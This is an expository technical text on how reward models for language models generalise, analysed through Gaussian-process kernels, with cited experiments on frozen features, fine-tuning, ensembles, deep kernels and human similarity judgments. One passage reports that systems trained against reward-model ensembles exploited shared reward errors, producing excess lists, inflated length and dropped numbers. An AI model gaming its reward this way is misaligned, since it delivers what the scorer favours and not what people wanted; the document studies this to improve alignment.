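Refusing every case whose highest similarity to any judged case is below 0.5 catches only the wrong prior mean. The learner's own kernel computes that similarity, so the rule lets through any case that the kernel wrongly scores as similar. A rule based on the raw price, such as refusing purchases above the judged range, would also stop the $1,000 purchase, whatever the length scale. But this kind of rule works only for features that developers thought to list.

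Checking predictions against people's scores for a new kind of case can expose all five errors. With exact scores, the prediction for the coin is off by 5.9 standard deviations, for the purchase by 4.6 and for the long answer by 3.0. The learner that ignores consent reports no uncertainty and is wrong by two points. The prediction for the action unlike any judged before is off by only 2.0 standard deviations, which is weak evidence, but the learner had reported its uncertainty in that case. Noise in the judgments weakens the test. If a single judgment has a noise variance of 1, the coin's discrepancy falls to 3.0 standard deviations, and averaging ten judgments raises it to 5.2.

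The check depends on developers choosing the right cases. Testing more thefts of sweets would not expose the swapped similarities if both learners treat those thefts as close to stealing candy. A good average can also hide a local failure, as it did at the peak in Hadji and Szabó's experiment, so developers need to examine each kind of case separately. Even a large random sample can miss rare errors. In the example with ten badly scored answers among 1,000, a random sample of 100 misses all ten about 35% of the time.

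People could instead judge the answers the learner scores highest, where those ten are likely to appear. A learner with the right prior doesn't overrate its top-scored answers on average, so if people keep scoring them lower than the learner did, something in its assumptions is wrong.

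## How far the kernel results carry over to language-model reward models

The results so far concern learners with a known, fixed kernel. A reward model built on a language model is such a learner if developers freeze the language model and train only the new linear layer on top. If they train the whole network, as they usually do, the kernel can change during training, and some of the results no longer hold.

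### A linear layer on frozen features

A language model turns a prompt and its answer into a list of numbers, φ(x), often a few thousand long. The linear layer gives each number a weight, so the score is r(x) = wᵀφ(x). Suppose training minimises the error on the judged cases plus a penalty proportional to ‖w‖². Any part of w at right angles to the features of every judged case would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The best w is therefore a weighted sum of those features, Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), and a new case gets the score

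r(x) = Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, x), where k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′)

If the judgments are numerical scores and the loss is squared error, this is the GP prediction with a prior mean of zero. The judgments determine the αᵢ, while pretraining determines φ and therefore the kernel.

An explicit penalty isn't essential. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that when the linear layer can fit every comparison, gradient descent turns w towards the smallest weights that put each preferred answer ahead of its rejected one by a fixed margin. This solution depends on the same kernel. They also note that reward models with frozen features have performed competitively.

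Freezing the features limits what the model can learn. With 4,096 features, at most 4,096 patterns have non-zero weight. Suppose one feature represents somebody taking something and another represents the owner agreeing. If no feature represents the combination, the layer can't learn that consent matters only when somebody takes something, however many judgments it is trained on.

### The kernel on pairs

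Learning from comparisons requires a kernel for differences in score. Suppose a and b are answers to one prompt, and c and d are answers to another. Expanding the covariance of r(a) − r(b) with r(c) − r(d) gives

k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d)

For frozen features, this equals (φ(a) − φ(b))ᵀ(φ(c) − φ(d)).

A baseline shared by all answers to a prompt adds the same amount to r(a) and r(b), so it drops out of their difference. In the kernel, the baseline adds a term that depends only on the two prompts, and this term cancels because it appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't determine the baseline. This is harmless when a system chooses among answers to one prompt, but it causes problems when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum of several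 models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own baseline. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which keeps the baselines near zero.

The cancellation also makes small errors in similarity more important. Suppose a and b answer one prompt, c and d answer another, and every answer has variance 1. The similarity is 0.95 between answers to the same prompt, 0.92 between a and c and between b and d, and 0.90 between a and d and between b and c. The pairwise kernel is then 0.04, while each difference in score has variance 0.10. If people judge a to be exactly one point better than b, the learner predicts that c is 0.4 points better than d. Lowering the similarity between a and c by 0.02 halves that prediction. A correlation computed over all answers' similarities could easily miss this error, because it would mostly reflect which prompts have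 similar topics.

### Fine-tuning as a small step

Developers usually train the language model's own weights as well. If these weights, θ, stay close enough to their starting values θ₀, the score is nearly linear in the change:

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + ∇r(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇r(x; θ₀) replaces φ(x), and the inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel. Two answers are similar under this kernel if the same small change in the weights would raise both their scores. The untrained model's score, r(x; θ₀), is the prior mean.

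Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether language models stay in the kernel regime during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. The kernel matched fine-tuning reasonably well on 12 tasks, and on 8 of these the training also behaved like a kernel method. On film-review sentiment with 64 examples per class, the kernel reached 89.2% accuracy and fine-tuning reached 89.7%. On classifying types of question, the kernel reached 77.8% and fine-tuning reached 93.2%. The criteria were lenient, since the linear approximation passed if it recovered half of fine-tuning's improvement.

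Kernel behaviour depended on a prompt that turned the task into filling in a missing word, which RoBERTa had learned to do in pretraining. Malladi and colleagues' theorem requires the pretrained model to be close to solving the task already, which they note is impossible with a randomly initialised output layer. Standard reward models have such a layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though they might still behave like kernel methods.

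A reward model's kernel changes during training. If r(x) = wᵀφ(x), the tangent kernel is φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) plus a second term that comes from changes in the features and grows with the square of w. If w starts at zero, the kernel is at first exactly the frozen-feature kernel, φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), and the second term appears as w grows.

Results from larger models are encouraging. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. The kernel's overall size changed, but its cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a linear approximation often described language models well after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

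Two kernels with a cosine of 0.99 can still differ in a way that matters. Suppose a kernel has two patterns with weights 1 and 0.01, and training raises the second weight to 0.1. The cosine between the old and new kernels is 0.996, but the learner now needs only about a tenth as many judgments to learn the second pattern.

Fine-tuning may not stay in the kernel regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) keep it there by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The penalty makes their bound on this distance level off instead of growing steadily with training time, but too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model perform worse. Their theorems assume squared error. None of these four studies tested kernel behaviour in a reward model trained on comparisons.

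### When training changes the kernel

A two-layer network shows how the kernel can change during training outside this regime. Suppose the network scores an answer as u₁v₁q + u₂v₂s, where q is quality and s is length, each +1 or −1. Its tangent kernel gives quality a weight of u₁² + v₁², which is 0.02 if u₁ and v₁ both start at 0.1. If they grow together until quality is worth one point (u₁v₁ = 1), the weight rises to 2, a hundredfold increase. Training can therefore correct an underweighted feature faster than it could if the kernel stayed fixed.

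Feature learning doesn't help when quality and length coincide in every judged case. Suppose the length weights u₂ and v₂ start at three times the values of the quality weights u₁ and v₁. All four grow by the same factor during training, so the network ends up giving 0.9 points for length and 0.1 for quality. A long, bad answer then scores +0.8, as it did with the fixed kernel that favoured length.

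*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes research on modular addition (addition on a clock face) in which networks that learned new features generalised from fewer examples than was possible in the early kernel regime. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theorem about nearly fixed features may explain why training converges in such cases, but not what the network learns.

New features can also transfer worse than the pretrained ones. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a representation to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would succeed. For agents absent from training, its score for separating successes from failures (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.795 with one training agent to 0.835 with two. But on benchmarks absent from training, it did no better than the untrained encoder, and sometimes worse, whatever the size of the training pool.

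### One language model, two kernels

The best evidence that kernels explain reward models comes from comparing two kinds of reward model that can share the same language model, data and loss. An explicit reward model puts a linear layer on the language model's features. An implicit one, which DPO trains, uses the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before.

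Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a comparison changes the score of a new answer when the features are frozen. In an explicit model, the change is a positive multiple of

k(new, preferred) − k(new, rejected)

In an implicit reward model, the change in a new answer's score is a sum over pairs of token positions. Each pair's similarity is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the actual tokens and can be negative. The score of a new answer can therefore fall when the preferred answer's score rises, even if the two answers say the same thing in different words.

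To test this, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time. Like the swapped learner in the coin example, the implicit models fitted every judged case but ranked nearly all the new ones backwards.

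They then trained both kinds of model on six language models, using either general chat comparisons or mathematics comparisons. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
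| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

These experiments trained all the weights, so the prediction for reworded answers held even though the features changed. But the frozen-feature analysis doesn't explain why the implicit models did better when the domain shifted from chat to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

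### What ensembles can average out

If pretraining supplies the prior, reward models with different pretraining should disagree most on answers unlike the judged ones, and Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models did. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of this work, reports that the reward model's pretraining seed heavily influenced the systems trained against it. The seed determined each model's initial weights and the sample of text it saw.

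Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that had different pretraining seeds to ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They used each ensemble's average score to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary higher than one from the original system 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

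The kernel view explains why changing only the fine-tuning seed helps less than changing the pretraining seed. With frozen features and a penalty on w, the best linear layer is unique, so five fully trained copies would give identical scores on every input, no matter how wrong their shared kernel was. Real copies disagree because their features change differently during fine-tuning or because training stops early. Different pretraining seeds produce different kernels, but the five models may still share errors because they have the same architecture and source of text.

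Suppose five reward models each have an error with variance 1, of which 0.8 comes from an error they all share. Averaging their scores reduces the error variance only to 0.84, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.8. The models' disagreement has a variance of just 0.2, so it greatly understates their error. Correspondingly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained system converges to the one that the biased average reward would produce.

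Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. After RLHF for helpfulness with an ensemble, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to each of these changes. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more of these failures than the larger reward model did, so a judge trained on the same preferences can overstate success.

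### Values from the base model

Some inherited differences concern recognisable values. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 wordings of questions about the best or worst thing ever. On the positive questions, models built on Llama ranked words for individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words for relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. A standard reward model discards the base model's word-prediction layer, so it must inherit these leanings through the features.

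When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on up to 106,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models shrank as they added data, but reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Within a single run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

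The gap shrinks, as one would expect if the pattern has the wrong weight but not zero weight. Some of the gap may remain because few comparisons were relevant to these values, or because training stopped too early for the model to learn a lightly weighted pattern. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

A large gap also remained in reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method keeps the word-predicting layer and penalises changes that would harm the model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this penalty may preserve the base model's values. Developers who keep a reward model close to its pretrained state may therefore make its behaviour easier to analyse, but they also make its inherited prior harder to correct.

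### Which results carry over

Current benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench don't test the parts of a prior separately. Neither does RMB, which has 25,845 test cases from 49 practical applications (*Reason Only When Needed*, 2026). A low score shows that a model generalises badly, but not whether its similarities, its feature weights or its prior mean are the cause. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites research that casts doubt on whether accuracy on such fixed datasets predicts how well a system performs after training on the rewards. The conclusions below therefore rest mainly on targeted experiments, and they concern reward models with all weights trained.

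| Kernel result | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to judged cases shapes the scores of new ones | Carried over | Explicit and implicit models treat reworded answers as their kernels predict |
| Errors in k∗ usually do more harm than errors in K | Untested | No experiment here varies the two separately in a reward model |
| Tuning the assumed noise repairs a wrong smoothness | Untested | The theorems need densely judged cases |
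| The prior decides scores outside the judged range | Carried over | Pretraining seeds and base models change them |
| Lightly weighted features need many more judgments | Plausible | Inherited values fade slowly, but training can change the weights |
| Features with zero weight stay unlearned | Exact only for frozen features | Training can create new features |
| Judgments can't separate features that always coincide | Carried over | Changing the features adds no information about which one people value |
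| Confidence can hide a wrong prior | Carried over | Ensemble members share errors |

A small experiment gives some support to the conclusion about lightly weighted features. Nguyen and colleagues pretrained networks on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then used reinforcement learning to improve them on the rare ones. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the starting kernel matched the labels of the rare digits, and the longer the network took to learn them. Prolonged training on rare digits also made the network forget common ones, which doesn't happen when a fixed kernel learns from all its judgments together.

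Errors in K could matter more for comparisons than for scored cases, because people give opposite verdicts on two answers that may be nearly identical. In the example with four answers, raising the similarity between a and b by 0.02 increases the predicted lead of c over d from 0.4 to 0.67 points. The same increase in the similarity between a and c raises it only to 0.6. With a noise variance of 0.1 on the judged difference, the second error has the larger effect. The predicted lead then starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.25 with the first error and 0.3 with the second. Real comparisons are noisy, so the usual ranking, in which errors in K matter less, may still hold.

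Smoothness has no direct counterpart in a linear layer with a finite number of features, but the layer's penalty acts like σ², the assumed noise. The length of training does too, since Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that more gradient steps correspond roughly to a weaker penalty. Developers who choose when to stop training are therefore already tuning something like the assumed noise. It is unknown whether this tuning can compensate for a poorly suited language model.

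Reversion to the prior mean doesn't carry over in its earlier form, because the kernel φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) need not fade with distance. The prior still decides scores outside the judged range. Suppose the only feature is the number of zeros in a stolen sum, 2 for $100 and 4 for $10,000, and people score the theft of $100 at −2. The linear layer predicts −4 for the larger theft, whereas the exponential kernel predicted −0.27. The linear trend is sensible here, but it would also keep rewarding longer answers beyond any length that people had judged. Real features level off, so the trend will stop at some point, but that point depends on the language model and not on the judgments.

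## Finding and correcting a wrong prior

Developers can use judgments to choose a kernel as well as to fit scores, but the usual method tests only the similarities among the judged cases. To learn how similar new cases are to those, developers can ask people to rate the similarity, predict verdicts on the new cases, or judge the general rule behind the predictions. Experiments with images support the use of similarity ratings, but there is less evidence that they work for human values.

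### What the scores reveal about a kernel

The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, is the probability density that a prior gives to the scores people actually gave. Developers commonly choose the kernel, or the kernel's parameters, that make it highest. With a prior mean of zero, its logarithm is

−½yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½log|K + σ²I| − (n/2)log 2π

The first term measures how well the scores fit the kernel, and the second penalizes complexity. The determinant |K + σ²I| is large when the kernel allows many different patterns of scores, and a prior that spreads its probability over many patterns gives less to each.

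The cross-similarities k∗ don't appear in this formula. The two learners in the coin example have the same K and the same scores, so both get a log marginal likelihood of −6.82, although one predicts −1.75 for taking a coin and the other +1.75. Their likelihoods would still be equal if more people scored the same two actions.

Once people have scored the coin, its similarities to the candy and the wallet become entries of K. A score of −1.75 would favour the right kernel by about 29 million to one if it were exact, and by about 90 to one if it had a noise variance of 1.

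Without a judgment on the new case, the scores can inform k∗ only through an assumption that ties it to K. Suppose the kernel compares actions by two features. Feature a is +1 for returning something and −1 for taking it, and feature o is +1 for money and −1 for sweets. The kernel is

k = w·aa′ + (1 − w)·oo′

The same w applies to every pair, so a value estimated from judged cases also applies to new ones. If people score a theft of sweets and a theft of money at −2 each, and a return of sweets and a return of money at +2 each, the marginal likelihood is 53 times higher at w = 0.9 than at w = 0.1 (with σ² = 1). But in the coin example, the only theft involves sweets and the only return involves money. Because the two features coincide, K is the same for every w, and the scores provide no evidence about w.

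### What fitting repairs

Fitting a few parameters can still correct many errors in smoothness, noise and scale. Sollich (2004), in *Can Gaussian Process Regression Be Made Robust Against Model Mismatch?*, analysed Gaussian process models whose parameters are set by maximising the evidence (marginal likelihood). When inputs have very many features, a model at the evidence maximum predicts as well as one with the right prior, even if its fitted noise level differs from the true one. But some models can't reach that maximum with the parameters they have, and maximising the evidence can then make their predictions worse.

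Fitting also helps with error bars. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) proved that if scores are exact and developers fit only the amplitude of a Matérn-type kernel, then at worst the learner becomes overconfident slowly. Fitting the amplitude widens the error bars where necessary but doesn't correct the prediction, as refitting the swapped learner showed.

Fitted parameters are less reliable outside the judged range, as Zhang's result on length scales would suggest. Coker and Doshi-Velez, in *Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data*, report that fitting typically gives the best predictions for cases like the training cases but causes problems for others. Of the three remedies they tried, they found some evidence for learning the smoothness more flexibly and for allowing larger surprises than a Gaussian does, but not for deep kernel learning.

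### Deep kernel learning

A deep kernel passes each case x through a neural network g and applies an ordinary kernel to the outputs, giving k(g(x), g(x′)). Training adjusts the network's weights, often to maximise the marginal likelihood. Judged and new cases go through the same network, so training on the judged cases' scores can also change the similarities between judged and new cases. A reward model with a Bayesian last layer has a deep kernel, since it applies a linear kernel to the network's features.

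With so many parameters, however, a high marginal likelihood no longer guarantees good predictions. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) fitted a deep kernel to 200 points from a smooth curve. The fit was jagged, very inaccurate outside the data, and worse than that of the same network trained without a GP. The kernel had assigned a similarity close to 1 even to pairs of distant points.

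Ober and colleagues found the same problem when predicting age from 23,708 photographs of faces. Doubling the number of photographs in each training step raised the approximate log marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43, but the average log-probability of the correct ages on test photographs fell from −4.7 to −10.4. They conclude that deep kernels succeed in practice mainly because training in small batches limits overfitting. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) likewise warns that a deep kernel can overfit a small dataset while appearing to have low complexity.

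Researchers dispute the cause. Ober and colleagues prove that once the amplitude is fitted, the first term of the log marginal likelihood always equals −n/2. They argue that further gains come mainly from shrinking the determinant, which a flexible kernel can do by making all cases similar. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that the fitted amplitude itself depends on the kernel, so the fit to the scores still matters.

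The coin example supports that reply. Raising the similarity between stealing candy and returning a wallet from 0.2 to 0.9 shrinks the determinant of the similarities, but the amplitude has to rise from 5 to 40 to fit the opposite scores, and the log marginal likelihood falls by 1.3. Lowering the similarity from 0.2 to −0.9 instead raises the log marginal likelihood by 1.7. A flexible kernel can therefore still increase the marginal likelihood by making cases with equal scores nearly identical and cases with opposite scores nearly opposite, whether or not those similarities help with new cases. The dispute affects only the explanation for the overfitting, not the measurements of it.

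Wilson and colleagues accept that marginal likelihood and generalization can diverge. They recommend maximising the probability of some of the judgments given the others, and report that this improves deep kernels, especially on small datasets. This is closer to a test of prediction, but if all the judgments come from the same narrow mix of cases, it still doesn't test predictions on new kinds of case, and neither does marginal likelihood.

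Ober and colleagues' remedy is to average over many plausible sets of network weights instead of choosing one. On the curve, this removed the overfitting and gave wide error bars outside the data. On the photographs, it cut the typical test error from 0.38 to 0.16 on a normalised scale. The same averaging cut an ordinary network's error from 0.40 to 0.16, so it seems to matter more than the kernel.

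### Inferring people's kernels from their predictions

One set of scores can't determine an unrestricted kernel. If developers chose K for the coin example by maximizing the marginal likelihood without restrictions, stealing candy and returning a wallet would have a correlation of −1 merely because people gave them opposite scores. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, avoid this by collecting many people's predictions from the same data. They treat each person's predictions as a random draw from the posterior of one shared GP and look for the kernel that makes all the predictions most probable. In a simulation with a known kernel, a single set of 20 predictions revealed only the fast variation, and it took several sets to reveal the long-range similarities, which extrapolation depends on.

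Twenty people then continued a series of curves, with the first curve repeated at the end. The kernel inferred from their answers showed that they expected distant points to remain related. By the end, their predictions were more confident and more accurate, but they still overestimated the long-range similarities. Another 40 people continued a sawtooth and a step pattern. For the sawtooth, the kernel inferred from one group of answers produced reasonable continuations, whereas predictions from a flexible kernel fitted only to the visible points soon returned to the prior mean.

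Developers could use the same idea to find cross-similarities between actions. They could describe an imaginary community that scores stealing candy −2 and returning a wallet +2, then ask people to predict its score for taking a coin. If K is known, an answer of −1.75 implies that the coin's similarity to the candy exceeds its similarity to the wallet by 0.7. If a second community scores both actions −2, an answer of −1.5 implies that the two similarities add up to 0.9. The coin's similarity is therefore 0.8 to the candy and 0.1 to the wallet. Real answers would be noisy, and people might refuse to reason from such odd verdicts, but nobody would have to put a number on similarity.

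### Training on similarity ratings

Most experimenters ask people about similarity directly. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 image classifiers with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The table gives average accuracy on three difficult sets of images for groups of five models, chosen by how well their similarities correlated with people's.

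| Correlation with people | Misleading photographs | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Nearest the average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The most human-like models did best, but the least human-like beat those in the middle. Learning from a few examples per class followed the same U-shape, which Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted from information theory. In their analysis, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as whether it is closer to A than to B, and a fraction ε of the answers are wrong under the student's own similarity structure. Compared with ε = 0, the minimum number of answers the student needs is about 1.9 times as large at ε = 0.1 and 8.4 times as large at ε = 0.3, and it becomes infinite at ε = 0.5. Above 0.5, the number falls again if the student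 knows that most answers are reversed, because it can then reverse them all.

The swapped learner in the coin example is such a student, because changing the sign of its prediction gives the right score. But knowing to change it requires a judgment on the coin or something like it. Architecture may also explain part of the U-shape. Every model in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like similarities are often sufficient for good generalization but not necessary.

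Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence than comparing existing models. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started with people's choices of the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted a large vision model's similarities between pictures to match these choices, used the adjusted model to label many new sets of three, and trained other vision models on the labels. A penalty kept each model's weights close to their original values.

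The researchers tested the result against odd-one-out answers they collected from 473 people. For broadly different objects, training raised the models' agreement with the majority from 36–57% to 66–69%, compared with 62% for individual people. Before the training, one model placed lizards near plants with similar colours and textures; afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Accuracy with one labelled example per class improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy on misleading photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of these gains could come from learning from a strong teacher model, regardless of how it judges similarity.

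The closest evidence for text and values comes from Wynn and colleagues, who mixed human similarity judgments into language-model kernels, and from Li and colleagues, who found that training on human moral judgments made attacks on a language model less successful.

The number of similarity ratings needed is a serious obstacle. Wynn and colleagues needed at least 24,500 to cover all pairs of 50 actions, but only 1,000 ratings to score every action on one value. At that rate, similarity ratings save effort only if developers reuse them for about 25 or more values, or train a model that extends them to unrated pairs, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did.

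### Whether human similarity is the right target

People's similarity ratings depend on what they have in mind. Someone thinking of objects may rate taking a coin closer to returning a wallet, while someone thinking of property rights will rate it closer to stealing candy. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for this context. Developers can ask how morally similar two actions are, but the more precisely they specify the value, the closer the rating comes to a comparison of two scores, so it might then be simpler to ask for the scores.

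Overall similarity may give little weight to a feature that one value depends on. Developers can ask for several kinds of similarity, such as intention, harm and consent, and use scores to fit a weight for each. This method again uses the kernel with weight w, so it works only if the judged cases vary those features separately.

People also disagree about which actions are similar. If half the raters have the right learner's similarities and half have the swapped learner's, the coin's average similarity to each judged action is 0.45 and the predicted score is zero, which is neither group's view. Wilson and colleagues found distinct groups among people who had seen the same pattern, and warn that averaging responses destroys the structure needed to infer a kernel. Fitting a separate kernel to each group avoids this but takes more data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured agreement only with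 pooled judgments, and Wynn and colleagues drew their value ratings from English speakers in the United States.

Finally, human extrapolation can be wrong. When Wilson and colleagues showed people five points and seven candidate curves, the curve with the highest marginal likelihood received 37% of first-place votes, while the curve that had generated the points received less than half as many. A reward model that copies such preferences about physical facts also copies the errors, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths name protein folding as a field where human similarity judgments may not help. For values, people's verdicts are the target, so the way people generalise is more likely to be right. But a verdict on a new drug dose also depends on what the drug does, and people may judge a real case differently from how they predicted they would. Their predictions are therefore a good source for a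 prior but can't replace judgments on the new cases.

### Having people judge the prior itself

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a simplified version of a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which people assess the general rule behind the predictions. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photos is standing on snow. A neural network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky in a field. People would find it far more plausible that the label means a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog.

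The method searches for a set of written instructions, z, that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The prior is how plausible people find the instructions, and each term in the sum is how probable they find the given label if the instructions are true. Nobody could assess every candidate set of instructions, so models learn to imitate both kinds of human assessment. People then use the best instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model trained on those labels labels the rest, so it never has to extrapolate from the old photographs to the new ones.

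In the coin example, "taking other people's things is bad" and "anything to do with money is good" explain the two scores equally well. If people find the first rule 1,000 times as plausible before seeing the scores, they will still find it 1,000 times as plausible afterward, and would judge taking the coin to be bad. Marginal likelihood can't provide this preference, because it measures only how well each rule explains the judged cases.

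The post describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard because words, unlike network weights, have no gradient to follow. The instructions might be too long for anyone to read, though the post suggests that AI systems could help people through them. Some knowledge may not fit into words at all. Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what each part does, but a note could mislabel a snow detector as a husky detector and still fit every training label. People would have to notice from the network's structure that the note is implausible. The method also requires models that can imitate people accurately.

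### Which pairs and cases to check first

Developers can't ask about every pair, but they can use the earlier formulas for the effect of a small error in one similarity to find where mistakes matter most. The table applies these formulas to the swapped learner's prediction for the coin and to the earlier prediction for borrowing a ladder after asking. The last column gives the difference between the new case's two similarities. The sign can't change unless that difference reaches zero.

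| New case | Shift from an error of 0.01 in one cross-similarity | Shift from an error of 0.01 between the judged cases | Difference that must vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a coin | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.7 |
| Borrowing a ladder | 0.20 | about 0.4 | 0.1 |

The similarities between borrowing the ladder and the two bicycle actions should be checked first, because a small error in them could change the sign of the ladder's score. The similarity between the two bicycle actions has a larger effect on the size of the score, but it can't change the sign here. People can determine the sign just by saying whether borrowing the ladder after asking is more like borrowing the bicycle with permission or without it.

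This ranking puts the coin last, although only the coin's kernel is badly wrong. Trying small changes to a kernel can't show that a very different one would fit the judgments equally well. Stephenson and colleagues' search for the smallest change that reverses a decision has the same limitation.

To find large errors, developers can compare rival kernels that explain the existing judgments about equally well, and ask people to judge the cases where the kernels' predictions differ most relative to their error bars. The coin would be a high priority because the two learners give it opposite scores, while another theft of candy that both score alike would be a low priority. The rival kernels could be built from human similarity ratings, taken from reward models with different base models, or designed to emphasise one feature at a time.

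However, rival models can share an error. If none of them accounts for consent, their predictions about borrowing without asking will match. Developers should therefore reserve some judgments for pairs of cases that people write to differ in a single feature, whether or not any model predicts a difference. For the same reason, they should get early judgments on long, bad answers if the training cases never separated length from quality, and on thefts of $10,000 if the training cases never went beyond $100.

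When a judgment exposes an error in the prior, adding it to the training data isn't enough. Suppose the swapped learner receives the coin's true score of −1.75 but keeps its kernel, which gives "return a lost purse" a similarity of 0.8 to both the coin and the wallet and 0.1 to the candy. Its prediction for returning the purse falls from 1.75 to 0.21, because the kernel applies the correct judgment about a theft to a good deed. Developers need to use the new score to choose a better kernel, and then test that kernel on a theft they didn't use to choose it.
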